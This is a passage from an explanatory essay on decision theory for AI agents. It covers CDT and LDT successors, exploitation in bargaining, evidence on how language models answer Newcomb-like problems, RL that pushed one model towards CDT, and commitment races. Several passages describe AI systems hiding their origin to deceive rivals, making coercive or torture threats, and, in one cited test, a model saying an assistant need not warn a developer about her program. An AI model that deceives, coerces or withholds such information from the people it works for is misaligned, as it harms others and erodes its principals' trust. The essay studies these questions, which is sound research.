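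3. The LDT agent foresaw this when it studied the old code, so it demands $9.99 and gets it.

If the parent's code had led it to build a firm successor, the LDT agent would have foreseen that and accepted $5, because demanding $9.99 would have earned it nothing. The parent misses this for the same reason that it declines the patch in Retro Blackmail. The successor also treats the LDT agent's policy as fixed when it builds its own successor, so the new agent inherits the weakness.

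But the parent builds a yielding successor here only to gain one cent. It might assign probability r to the LDT agent reading the successor's code and offering fair terms to a firm one. A firm successor is then worth $5 × r and a yielding one $0.01, so the parent builds the firm one if r is above 0.2%. If the LDT agent demanded less and left the successor $1, the parent would build the yielding one unless r was above 20%. An LDT agent can therefore take nearly everything only from a parent that is almost certain its choice of successor won't affect the offer.

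### Who counts as a successor?

Cohen doubted that an LDT agent could tell which agents were successors of a CDT agent. "Successor" couldn't mean every agent created after a CDT agent existed, because some humans have already followed CDT and the LDT agent would have to treat everyone as a victim. He asked whether an LDT AI would get an offer of one cent because its human creator had a CDT ancestor.

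Yudkowsky replied that son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents would tend to converge on building, and that it is as well defined as CDT itself. Cohen still thought the successor could be almost anything, depending on what adversaries the CDT agent building it expected. He argued that if LDT agents treated some kind of program fairly, a CDT agent would build that kind. Yudkowsky didn't answer this argument in the exchange.

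A later essay in favour of building an aligned causal decision theorist considers two narrower definitions of the agents an LDT agent might target. The first covers later agents whose goals resemble those of an earlier CDT agent. This would include every AI with human goals, because some humans have followed CDT. The second covers agents that a CDT agent made on purpose, any that those agents made on purpose, and so on. This would include an AI if one of its engineers had ever been a causal decision theorist, or had a parent who was. The essay adds that MIRI's researchers set aside problems as unfair if the outcome depends on something other than the agent's behaviour, and that this applies to problems in which an agent is mistreated because of its parentage.

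These objections work against an LDT agent that penalizes others for having CDT ancestors, but the LDT agent in the table only needs to predict what the parent will build. It demands $9.99 because it predicts that this parent will build an AI that pays. If it predicted that an engineer with a CDT grandfather would build a firm AI, it would do better to accept $5.

Cohen's objection does show, though, that the LDT agent has to keep to its demand whatever the successor turns out to be, since otherwise the parent would have a causal reason to build a firm one. This is awkward because if the forecast is wrong, the LDT agent turns down $5 and gets nothing. Let f be the probability that the successor is firm. The demand earns $9.99 × (1 − f) on average, which is more than $5 if f is below about one half. A moderately good forecast is therefore enough to make the demand worthwhile.

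### A first AI with no rivals

Cohen also had an argument that didn't depend on what the successor was like. If the first highly capable AI had unlimited computing power, he argued, it would gain a decisive advantage and prevent anyone from ever building a challenger. Even a more limited AI would bring about an "existential win", by his standard, only if it could do the same. Once people knew how to build such an AI, a better decision theory would add nothing. Cohen admitted that resting his case on this argument would concede a good deal, since it no longer requires the successor to be hard to exploit.

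Yudkowsky didn't answer this argument in the exchange either. His own proposal for restricting a CDT agent to bounded tasks also relies on the first AI to stop the next one from destroying the world.

The argument is strong if one AI gets far ahead of every other. It fails if several developers build comparable AIs within a short time, because a rival could then set its terms before anyone could stop it. It also covers only the places the leading AI controls. In an older online discussion of CDT, one participant worried about alien AIs that an AI from Earth might meet much later. An alien AI could commit itself to starting a mutually destructive war against any descendant of a CDT agent that didn't hand over 99% of its resources.

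Another participant asked why the alien would single out CDT, since it could threaten anyone. The first replied that the threat would certainly look profitable against a CDT descendant, while an updateless agent might refuse to pay because it would consider how its willingness to pay affected the alien's decision to make the threat. The first participant conceded that this was only a possibility, since nobody had fully specified updateless decision theory.

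### Hiding where it came from

In the 2018 discussion, Linda Linsefors pointed out that Yudkowsky's argument assumes the LDT agent knows the successor's history. The successor might trick the LDT agent into believing that it had always followed something like LDT, or just leave its origin in doubt. With the right changes to its code, it would then no longer be exploitable. Yudkowsky did not answer this point in the discussion.

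A CDT parent would have a reason to hide its successor's origin, because destroying records or refusing inspection causally affects what others learn later. But it can't recover a copy of its code that someone has already taken. In the older discussion, the participant who worried about aliens suggested that a powerful enough alien AI might not need a copy, because it could work out the laws of physics and the universe's initial conditions, then simulate history until it reached the code. Others objected that the simulation wouldn't tell the alien AI where it was if several places matched its observations, and that quantum randomness would keep the simulation from following a single history. At best, the alien AI would probably have a range of guesses about where another AI came from.

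An LDT agent's doubt about the successor's origin may not be enough to protect the successor. The LDT agent could make the same demand of every AI whose origin it didn't know. By the calculation above, it would gain from this unless roughly half of them would refuse. The successor is therefore safe only if the LDT agent can't distinguish it from enough AIs that would refuse.

In some populations, hiding even gives a CDT agent an advantage. In one thought experiment, two worlds are full of LDT agents who play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours without knowing whom they are playing. Alice is born in one world and follows LDT like everyone else. Bob is born in the other with a mutation that makes him follow CDT, but he looks like his neighbours. If the neighbours cooperate, Alice gets 2 points a game and Bob gets 3, using the payoffs from earlier. The neighbours could discourage people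 from creating CDT agents by threatening to defect against everyone, but the threat wouldn't prevent Bob's mutation, which is random.

### An exploiter who isn't an LDT agent

Someone can take money from a CDT agent without following LDT or making a binding demand. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each, of which a buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time.

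Whichever box the buyer takes has only a 25% chance of holding $3, so the buyer loses an average of $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25. An EDT agent therefore buys nothing. A CDT agent treats the contents as fixed. The seller left at most one box empty, so by the agent's own estimate before it chooses, at least one box has a 50% or higher chance of containing $3. The agent expects that box to be worth at least $1.50, so it buys the box for $1, but as soon as it has paid, it expects to have lost money.

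The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The CDT agent still expects to gain at least 5 cents, but loses 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that a seller can predict a deterministic program perfectly if she knows its source code.

As in Newcomb's problem, the agent will rewrite itself to refuse only if it expects the seller to read the new code before she fills the boxes. Suppose the agent thinks she will read it with probability r, and that if she doesn't, either box is equally likely to be the full one. It then values buying at 0.5 × (1 − r) − 0.25 × r dollars, which is positive unless r is above two thirds. The agent therefore keeps buying unless it thinks the seller will probably check, whereas in the Ultimatum Game a suspicion of 0.2% was enough to make the parent hold firm.

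Tossing a coin that the seller can't predict would turn the agent's loss into an average profit of 50 cents. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to buying the better-looking box. Oesterheld and Conitzer also note that a seller who can see the coin might empty both boxes in response. They mention a cautious version of CDT that considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by the worst of them. This version would buy nothing and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

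### What an exploiter needs

All these schemes require an opponent who knows where the agent came from, can use this to predict the agent's behaviour, and sets terms independently of the rewrite. How easily an opponent could meet each requirement depends on whether it is on the same planet as the agent.

| The opponent must | AIs on Earth | Distant agents that can never interact |
|---|---|---|
| Know the agent's origin | Plausible | Doubtful for a particular AI, less so for a general type |
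| Predict the agent's behaviour | Plausible with its code | Possible only roughly |
| Set its terms independently of the rewrite | Unlikely to last | Certain |

On Earth, rivals could learn about an AI's origin from leaked code, former employees or its developers' publications. Predicting the AI is harder if it is very large or constantly receives new information, but a seller only needs to do slightly better than chance.

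Independence from the rewrite is the least likely of the three. *The Commitment Races problem* argues that the order in which agents learn about each other matters, rather than clock time, so an opponent built years later could still rely on an archived copy of the parent's code. But an opponent that bargains with the successor will normally keep learning about it. The opponent would have to disregard this new evidence when setting its terms, and the parent would have to be nearly sure that it would.

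Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an LDT agent takes $9.99 out of every $10, therefore seems unlikely among AIs on Earth. Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller is a more realistic danger, because the agent keeps buying from her even if it suspects that she might check its new code. Her old information would become less useful as the successor learned things she didn't know, but she could raise the stakes while it was still useful.

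### Agents that can never meet

The rewrite can't affect an agent so far away that no signal will ever pass between it and the AI. But such an agent can't collect $9.99 from the AI or sell it a box either. It could threaten to do something terrible in its own region, but son-of-CDT would ignore the threat, because giving in wouldn't cause the distant agent to stop. A participant in the older discussion counted this in CDT's favour. However, the remaining flaw also makes son-of-CDT miss any benefits from acausal trade.

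Suppose two AIs are in regions that can never interact, and each cares about what happens in both. Each has resources worth 1 unit to itself, but could use them to make something worth 2 units to the other. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma. Two LDT agents that could predict each other well enough would both give. A CDT agent considers only the 1 unit it would lose by giving, so it keeps its resources. No successor it builds will give either, because no rewrite can affect the other region. A distant LDT agent that foresaw this would keep its own resources too.

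One reader of the essay in favour of CDT believed that most of the value people could create lies in regions they can never reach. Starting with CDT could then lose almost all of that value, because no later rewrite would recover the trade with those regions. The author replied that nobody can do anything for those regions, because a person can change which algorithm their brain runs but not what that algorithm outputs, which is a mathematical fact. The author thought that even 0.1% of the resources for AI safety would be too much to spend on whether people can change mathematics, and wanted to secure the reachable world first.

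The reader agreed that nobody can change mathematics but would still cooperate with a twin. If physics is deterministic, the agent's own act is also a settled fact, and CDT requires imagining acts that will never happen, just as LDT does. The author admitted that they would defect against a twin, but wished to be someone who wouldn't. Their disagreement about distant regions is therefore the same as their disagreement about whether to cooperate with a copy in the next room, with much more at stake. Someone who would cooperate with the copy has a reason to take acausal trade seriously.

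That person might still expect little from it. A distant agent is unlikely to be an exact copy, and with these payoffs an EDT agent gives only if the other's choice matches its own more than 75% of the time. Neither the essay's author nor the reader estimated how many distant agents would match that closely. An AI that cares only about places it can reach would gain nothing from such a trade.

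## Whether reflection leads different agents to one theory

Two AIs could both be highly intelligent even if one would cooperate with its copy in a prisoner's dilemma and the other would defect. If enough reflection would lead both to the same decision theory, the theory their developers gave them would matter only for the losses it caused before then. Otherwise, the developers' choice could permanently affect how the AIs act.

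### More like a belief or more like a value?

Two AIs could agree on every fact about the world and still want different things, such as paperclips and stamps. Observation can't settle that difference the way it can settle a disagreement between astronomers about where a comet will be next month.

In the discussion that followed Tyre's question, one participant thought decision theory was probably more like values, and saw no reason for sufficiently intelligent beings to converge on one theory. For example, the participant said, CDT agents and EDT agents would modify themselves into different things. A critic found this extremely unlikely, and asked whether there was really no sense in which greater intelligence reliably leads an agent to cooperate with its copies.

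The participant replied that CDT agents will certainly rewrite themselves to cooperate with a twin, but that the theory they adopt, son-of-CDT, still behaves differently from whatever EDT agents turn into. The discussion then narrowed the difference to cases where the rewrite can't affect the twin, such as when the twin is too far away for any signal to reach.

The critic accepted this but still didn't think it made decision theory like a value, because reasoners' beliefs don't fully converge either. A Bayesian reasoner starts from a "prior", the probabilities it assigns before seeing the evidence, and some reasoners with different priors never reach the same beliefs.

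Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 75% of the time. Ann initially puts the chance that it is biased at 1%, Ben at 50%, and Carl at zero. After 80 tosses with 60 heads, Ann's figure is 99.7% and Ben's is above 99.99%. Carl's is still zero, and no number of further tosses will change it.

The critic suspected that decision theories also fall into classes, with a lot of convergence inside each, and guessed that one class contains every mind that actually exists. The critic wasn't confident about this and said nobody had studied it.

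The behaviour of CDT agents gives the guess some support. CDT agents that rewrite themselves on different days adopt the same kind of rule with different cutoffs. Over time, more of the predictors they meet will use information gathered after all those cutoffs, and all the agents will take one box from those predictors. Much of the disagreement on Earth could gradually disappear without anyone changing their mind about what makes a choice rational. But a CDT agent's view of a twin it can never affect is like Carl's view of the coin, because waiting won't make the twin's choice an effect of the rewrite.

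DiGiovanni adds that agents can share a decision theory without sharing a decision procedure. No real agent can calculate everything its theory calls for, so two agents with the same theory may take different shortcuts. Someone can also follow an updateless procedure while rejecting updateless decision theory as an account of what makes a choice rational. Son-of-CDT's makers would be in roughly that position.

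### What an EDT agent becomes

The participant who compared decision theory to values didn't say what an EDT agent would turn itself into. We can explore this using Evidential Blackmail, the case of the honest researcher and the possible scandal. Soares and Fallenstein designed it to answer philosophers who think enough self-knowledge will usually stop an EDT agent from acting just to get good news.

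Suppose the agent hears about the researcher's scheme before any message arrives, and can choose which program will deal with it.

| Program | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pays if asked** | Message comes, loses $100 million | No message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| **Refuses if asked** | No message, loses nothing | Message comes, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

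Installing either program gives the agent no evidence about whether there is a scandal, so EDT uses the same 0.4% in both rows and recommends the program that refuses to pay. Once the message has arrived, EDT recommends paying, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. If the agent first gets the chance to rewrite itself at this point, it installs a program that pays.

An agent that has one message in hand and expects another next year, about a different scandal, would install a program that pays this time and refuses next time. This resembles son-of-CDT, which takes one box from some predictors and two from others, but the dividing line is in a different place. In the notation used earlier, an EDT agent choosing a policy π at time t maximises

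E_t[U | install π]

where a CDT agent maximises E_t[U | do(install π)]. The EDT formula lets the installation count as evidence about anything the agent is still unsure of, including the past. It can't count as evidence about something the agent already knows.

Newcomb's problem separates the two lines. The agent can rewrite itself at 7am, and in the last row the boxes are transparent.

| The agent's situation at 7am | CDT agent installs | EDT agent installs | LDT agent installs |
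|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor will scan it at 8am | One box | One box | One box |
| She scanned it at 6am, and it hasn't seen what is in the box | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| She scanned it at 6am, and it has seen the million | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box |

When a CDT agent decides how to rewrite itself, it ignores any correlation between its choice and things it can't affect, including everything that has already happened. An EDT agent takes those correlations into account unless they involve facts it has already learned. It can therefore protect itself by rewriting before it learns those facts, whereas a CDT agent gains nothing by avoiding information.

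This account of EDT's successor is derived from the definitions, not from a published proof. It also assumes that installing a program is evidence only about the predictor, which may not be true. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to choose badly and will choose well only if cosmic rays disturb its hardware. If it chooses well, its hardware has probably been damaged, so EDT can rate the better choice as worse. Similarly, an EDT agent that was nearly sure it would leave its code alone might treat any urge to rewrite itself as evidence of a fault.

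If the derivation is right, the participant's example holds up. An EDT agent that knows little about its distant twins would build a successor that trades with them, and a CDT agent wouldn't. But if an EDT agent had already worked out exactly what a distant twin would do, it would see no reason to give the twin anything either. Two EDT agents could therefore also behave differently because one had thought about the question for longer.

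### Could a track record settle it?

A comment on *Why Reflective Stability is Important* suggests that if one decision theory is simply more rational, AIs that start with different ways of making decisions might converge on it as they improve. They would need some way to identify that theory, most obviously by comparing how well each theory performs.

DiGiovanni argues that performance can't show this. In his dialogue between two copies of an AI, one copy defends its principles of reasoning because they have worked. The other objects that anyone judging what has worked must already rely on such principles. Decision theories have the same problem. Suppose 200 people play Newcomb's problem, 100 take one box and 100 take both, and the predictor is right about 99 people in each group.

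| | Average winnings | Average amount left behind, given what was in the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **One-boxers** | $990,000 | $1,000 |
| **Two-boxers** | $11,000 | $0 |

Nobody disputes these numbers, but defenders of EDT point to the winnings and defenders of CDT point to the money left behind. EDT and LDT disagree in a similar way when the boxes are transparent. An EDT agent that sees a full box compares the players who also saw one, and among them, those who took both boxes left with $1,000 more. An LDT agent compares whole policies, so it also counts the players who found an empty box because they would have taken both.

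A controlled experiment wouldn't settle the disagreement between CDT and EDT. Experimenters could assign one-boxing and two-boxing programs to AIs by lottery. If the predictor scans the AIs after the lottery, the one-boxing programs earn more, as even a CDT agent would have predicted. If she scans them before the lottery and can't foresee its outcome, the two-boxing programs earn $1,000 more, as even an EDT agent would have predicted, because a program assigned by lottery is no evidence about an earlier scan. The theories disagree when an agent's own reasoning both produces its choice and reveals what the predictor foresaw. The experiment doesn't test that case, because the lottery determines what each AI chooses.

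The best reply to DiGiovanni judges each theory by its own standard, so it doesn't require agreement on what good performance is. A CDT agent that expects a predictor to scan it will use CDT to rank another program above CDT. An EDT agent that expects the blackmailer's message will likewise use EDT to rank another program above EDT. Both theories therefore fail this test, while Yudkowsky and Soares claim that LDT passes it. But Burgess and Joyce don't regard failing it as a defect, and son-of-CDT also passes, so the test narrows the choice of theory but doesn't determine it.

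Even if DiGiovanni is right, decision theory isn't necessarily a matter of taste. Past successful predictions can't prove that the future will resemble the past either, since such a proof would assume its conclusion, yet capable reasoners agree that the sun will rise tomorrow. DiGiovanni thinks that rational belief and rational choice both lack a clear objective test, but he doesn't think that views about either reduce to preferences in the usual sense.

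People may agree that the sun will rise tomorrow partly because evolution removed creatures that couldn't learn from experience. Two-boxers faced no comparable selection pressure. Training is the closest thing AIs have to evolution, so the views of trained models are worth examining.

### What language models say

In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions on Newcomb-like problems, now called DTBench. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the current version as 537 multiple-choice questions, most of which Oesterheld wrote. Of these, 407 have correct answers and measure how well a model reasons about predictions and copies. Random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 ask for the model's own attitude, such as whether it recommends taking one box.

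The 2024 paper found that models were more likely to one-box if they scored higher on the capability questions or on general tests. Later models show the same pattern. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding, from tests of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT. In later DTBench results, the correlation between capability and rejecting CDT was 0.97 among Anthropic's models, about 0.55 among OpenAI's and 0.8 across all developers.

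This looks like convergence, but it is unclear towards which theory, because DTBench mostly doesn't distinguish EDT from LDT. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, added the smoking lesion problem. The models took one box and smoked, the combination FDT recommends.

The models also didn't reach their views independently. They learned from overlapping text, including many arguments from LessWrong, the online forum where much of the work on LDT first appeared, and some developers may have trained their models on other models' output. The DTBench researchers say the cause of the correlation is unclear. They checked whether stronger models were just better at applying a preference that all models share, and found that general capability still predicted a model's attitude after they allowed for how well it understood the scenario. That makes the simplest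 version of this explanation less likely but doesn't rule out imitation.

A model's answer can also depend on how the question is worded. One tester found that Claude Fable took two boxes in Newcomb's problem when asked in the ordinary way, but one box when told to ignore what philosophers think. It is therefore unclear whether the model has a settled view of its own.

### What they do in a game

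To study choices rather than opinions, Kundu and colleagues put nine models in a Prisoner's Dilemma, told each one how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%, and sampled every choice ten times. Without a similarity score, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

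Of the other three models, GPT 5.4 mini defected even when told the other player was 100% similar, often reasoning as a causal decision theorist would. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every similarity level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but stopped cooperating as the score rose further, which no theory in this debate recommends.

The models' written reasoning shows how agents can share a theory and still act differently. Many models treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice, as an EDT agent might. They then had to guess what the other player would do the rest of the time. For example, the score might be 70%, with the payoffs used earlier, where mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points, mutual defection earns each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets nothing.

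| If the other player doesn't match | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does the opposite | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 | Defect |
| It defects regardless | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.0 | Cooperate |

Most of the models assumed that a player who didn't match them would defect, and a few assumed it would do the opposite of whatever they did. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff above 50% similarity on the first assumption, but only above 75% on the second. EDT doesn't determine which assumption to make. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise.

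### Training a model towards CDT

If reflection alone were driving models away from CDT, training on unrelated goals shouldn't easily bring them back. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* tested this in 2026 on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, using reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score.

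In a series of stories, Kimi played a Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical copy of itself. In one, two stallholders at a fair each decided whether to keep the standard price (cooperate) or slash it (defect). If both cooperated, each got 1 point, and if both defected, each got nothing. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the other lost 1.

1. Kimi answered each story 16 times.
2. The experimenters scored each answer by its average result against the other 15.
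3. They reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it.

Suppose eight answers cooperate and eight defect. Each cooperating answer meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, and averages −1/15 of a point. Each defecting answer meets eight cooperators and seven defectors, and averages 16/15. Training therefore favours defection whenever the answers differ, even though a model that always defects gets 0 against itself and one that always cooperates gets 1. The scoring treats the other answers as fixed, just as a CDT agent treats its copy's choice as fixed.

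Kimi's opinions changed along with its play. In 1,000 samples, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to call CDT the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers switched from favouring EDT to favouring CDT, and two switched the other way. Kimi said that cooperating with a twin is irrational in 18 of 20 tries, up from none. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that situation, it still never said yes, and in its reasoning it tended to eventually conclude that cooperating is rational.

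The experimenters warn that they designed the training to produce the effect with little training time. They think that developers are very unlikely to train a commercial model on anything so close to a twin Prisoner's Dilemma, and that further training might easily undo the change. They don't know how large the effect would be in practice. Still, 70 steps of training changed what a capable model said about an abstract philosophical question without giving it any new arguments. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models have reached a theory by reasoning and will keep it.

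### From answers to successors

A model's answers show whether it understands the theories and which it will endorse when asked. By August 2026 there was little doubt that models could understand them. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of DTBench's capability questions correctly. Models do less well at judging philosophical arguments and keeping their opinions consistent. On an index that combines all three skills, the best model scored 73.6, and the researchers think the highest achievable score is about 91. They note that AI training depends on reliable feedback, so models tend to be weaker on questions where nobody can check the answer.

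In the experimenters' comparison with Kimi, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT 100 times out of 100. But an AI building a successor would choose training data, practice environments and ways of scoring answers, perhaps without thinking about decision theory at all. Either model could pick a scoring method like the one used on Kimi because it was cheap and familiar, and produce a successor that leaned towards CDT.

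One question comes closer to testing this. In it, a developer asks an assistant whether her machine-learning program will behave as she wants, and the assistant notices that the program will produce an agent that follows CDT more closely than EDT. The model is asked whether the assistant must warn her. According to a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Claude Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. The commenter points out that the answer depends on more than which theory the model prefers. A model might think that the choice of decision theory is the developer's to make, or that the difference is too small to mention.

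Models are not yet ready to do this work alone. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the model well below the company's human researchers and engineers in AI research and development. Meanwhile, researchers could ask models to choose a successor's program in the three situations at 7am, where CDT, EDT and LDT agents would each make a different set of choices. They could then let the models build and train the successor, and check whether it behaved as the models said it should.

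## Commitments made before the correction

An AI that would eventually reach a good decision theory could still do lasting damage first, by irrevocably committing itself to a later choice. The CDT agent that rewrote itself at 7am profited from such a commitment. But when two agents can each commit, and each gains by doing so before learning what the other has done, they are in a commitment race. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and safety researcher, described the danger in 2019 in *The Commitment Races problem*.

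### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo's argument is about agents he calls consequentialists, a word he uses more narrowly than philosophers do. They choose actions entirely for their expected consequences, regardless of how their options arose. If someone else's malice left them with only bad options, they still pick the best of those. CDT and EDT agents both fit this description.

Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating. He also calls them cowards, because they give in to a credible threat whenever refusing would be worse for them. Concern for their reputation usually restrains them. A child who hands over his lunch money today may have to do it every day, so even a consequentialist child has a reason to refuse. But this concern doesn't restrain them when the stakes are very high or nobody else will find out.

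The game of Chicken shows why moving first is an advantage. Alice and Bob drive straight at each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob swerves | Bob drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Alice drives straight** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

If Alice throws her steering wheel out of the window while Bob is watching, he can get 1 by swerving or −10 by driving straight, so he swerves and she gets 3. If Bob had thrown his out first, she would have swerved.

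If both throw out their wheels before looking, they crash. Let q be the probability that Bob is waiting to see what Alice does, and suppose that two drivers who both wait will agree to swerve. Alice's expected payoffs are:

- Commit without looking: 3q − 10(1 − q)
- Look first: 2q + 1(1 − q)

Committing is better if q is above 11/12, or about 92%. If each driver is 95% sure that the other is waiting, each expects 2.35 points from committing and 1.95 from looking, so both commit and both get −10. A worse crash makes them more cautious but doesn't remove the incentive. Even if a crash meant −100 points, Alice would still commit if she were more than about 99% sure. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), notes more generally that for agents with sufficiently extreme beliefs or preferences, a conflict can be worth risking even if it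 ends up leaving everyone worse off.

Derek Parfit described a similar trap in 1984. Two people share a desert island. One has a bomb, becomes someone who always carries out his threats, and uses the bomb to enslave the other. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. This works until the bomber forgets the change and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, and the bomb kills them both. Parfit thought it was rational for the slave to change himself but irrational for him to refuse to hand over the coconut.

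### What "first" means

Moving first, in Kokotajlo's sense, means committing before learning of the other's commitment, whatever the date on the calendar.

Suppose engineers finish Alice, now an AI, in 2030 and Bob in 2040. In 2035 Alice studies the kind of AI that Bob's makers are likely to build, and works out that it will demand nearly everything and never back down. If Alice is a consequentialist, she will plan to give in to Bob, so he has moved first even though he doesn't exist yet. If Alice had bound herself to refuse before thinking about his makers, and Bob had learned of this before making his own commitment, he would have had to adapt to her.

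An agent can also protect itself by avoiding learning about its rivals' commitments. One reader pointed out that a driver gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel if the other driver is blindfolded. Kokotajlo replied that putting on the blindfold is itself a commitment, because the blindfolded driver has resolved to act on what she already believes and hopes that others will adjust. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) includes this among the moves agents can make before bargaining. An agent might block information about a rival's commitments to show the rival that early demands won't influence it. This is risky because the rival might do the same.

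### Many commitments at once

An agent that becomes updateless fixes one policy in advance for all its later choices, whereas throwing out a steering wheel settles only one choice.

A problem called counterfactual mugging shows the appeal of updatelessness. Someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks the agent for $100 and offers nothing in return. On tails, he gives it $1,000 if he predicts that it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450. A CDT or EDT agent that has seen heads keeps its $100, so before the toss it would want to commit itself to paying. An updateless agent pays without needing a separate commitment for this case or any other.

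However, the policy has to cover situations that the agent has barely thought about. If the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions could affect its choice, there are more than a million combinations of answers, and one rewrite determines what it will do in all of them. The agent picks the policy using its beliefs at the time. Suppose it believes that 95% of its rivals will give in to a threat, and adopts a policy of making threats and carrying them out. If half of its rivals actually refuse, it gets into ten times as many fights as it expected. It could have planned to soften its demands on discovering this, but only if it had thought of the possibility and judged in advance that such a plan would be worthwhile.

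Kokotajlo thinks updateless agents can be both bullies and cowards. An updateless agent makes demands of others that it expects to study it later and give in, and it plans to give in to demands that it believes others have already committed to. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He is now glad he had no way to bind himself to that.

### Thinking for too long

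Agents can learn by thinking as well as by looking. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updatelessness, replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with the trillionth digit of pi. An agent that doesn't know whether the digit is odd or even can treat it like a coin toss. If the agent calculates the digit and finds that it is being asked to pay, it no longer sees any reason to do so. An agent that expects to face this problem may therefore want to avoid calculating the digit, even though knowing more mathematics would help it elsewhere.

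In bargaining, each side has to work out what the other will do. Suppose Alice simulates Bob to prepare for a negotiation. At first she learns roughly what he wants, which helps her. If she lets the simulation run longer, she sees him commit to demanding 90% of what they are dividing. A consequentialist would then settle for 10%, since the alternative is a fight. Bob may have made the commitment only because he expected her to simulate him for that long. She would have done better to stop earlier, but it's hard to know when to stop without knowing what the simulation will show next.

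Soto adds that an agent can run into this trouble without a detailed simulation. Reasoning about a game's basic incentives already gives it some information about its opponent, so it may want to commit before it has thought much.

The April 2025 LessWrong post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) imagines a prosperous civilization in 2050 that asks its aligned AI to simulate other ways history could have gone. Some simulations contain a rogue AI that wants only paperclips and has foreseen that someone might be watching. It threatens to simulate the watchers and torture them unless they make paperclips too. Ending the simulation would not remove the threat, because a similar AI may exist elsewhere in the universe. If the watchers had committed, before running the simulation, to refuse all threats, the rogue AI would have gained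 nothing by threatening them.

### Two ideas of fairness

An agent that binds itself to refuse all threats has to decide what counts as a threat. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about commitment races, then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so when they meet many years later, they may disagree about whether a demand is bullying.

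He gives no numbers, but a simple case shows how the two rules can clash. A and B have 10 units of computing power to divide. Each unit is worth 1 to whichever gets it, but B can use at most 5. If they don't agree, neither gets anything.

The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains. If A gets a units and B gets the rest, the product is a × (10 − a), which is highest when each gets 5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could have hoped for. A could have hoped for 10 and B for 5, so A gets twice as much as B. A gets about 6.67 and B about 3.33, which is two thirds of each side's maximum.

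Both rules are reasonable. B can argue that if it could have used all 10 units, everyone would have agreed on 5 each, so being unable to use more than 5 shouldn't reduce its share. A can argue that an equal split gives B everything it can use but gives A only half of what A can use.

Now suppose A has bound itself to punish any division that gives it less than 6.67, and B any that gives it less than 5. Together they demand 11.67 units, but there are only 10. They fight over the missing 1.67, and if the fight destroys everything, both end up with nothing. If they had met before committing, they could have tossed a coin to choose a rule, which would have been worth 5.83 to A and 4.17 to B on average. Discovering a better decision theory doesn't help them now, because they designed their commitments to survive a change of mind.

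### Would a capable AI see the danger?

Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent agent could make such a stupid commitment, because it is under pressure to commit early, when it may be much less wise than it later becomes. All the agents would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the others. He describes a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks readers to imagine how badly this would have gone if she could have made binding commitments.

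Others point out that people rarely make serious threats or get into destructive fights. Kokotajlo replies that people can't commit themselves for life just by deciding to, whereas an AI may be able to by changing its code. Its threats may be easier to believe, and its victims may find it harder to retaliate. He adds that people do fight when there is no authority over them.

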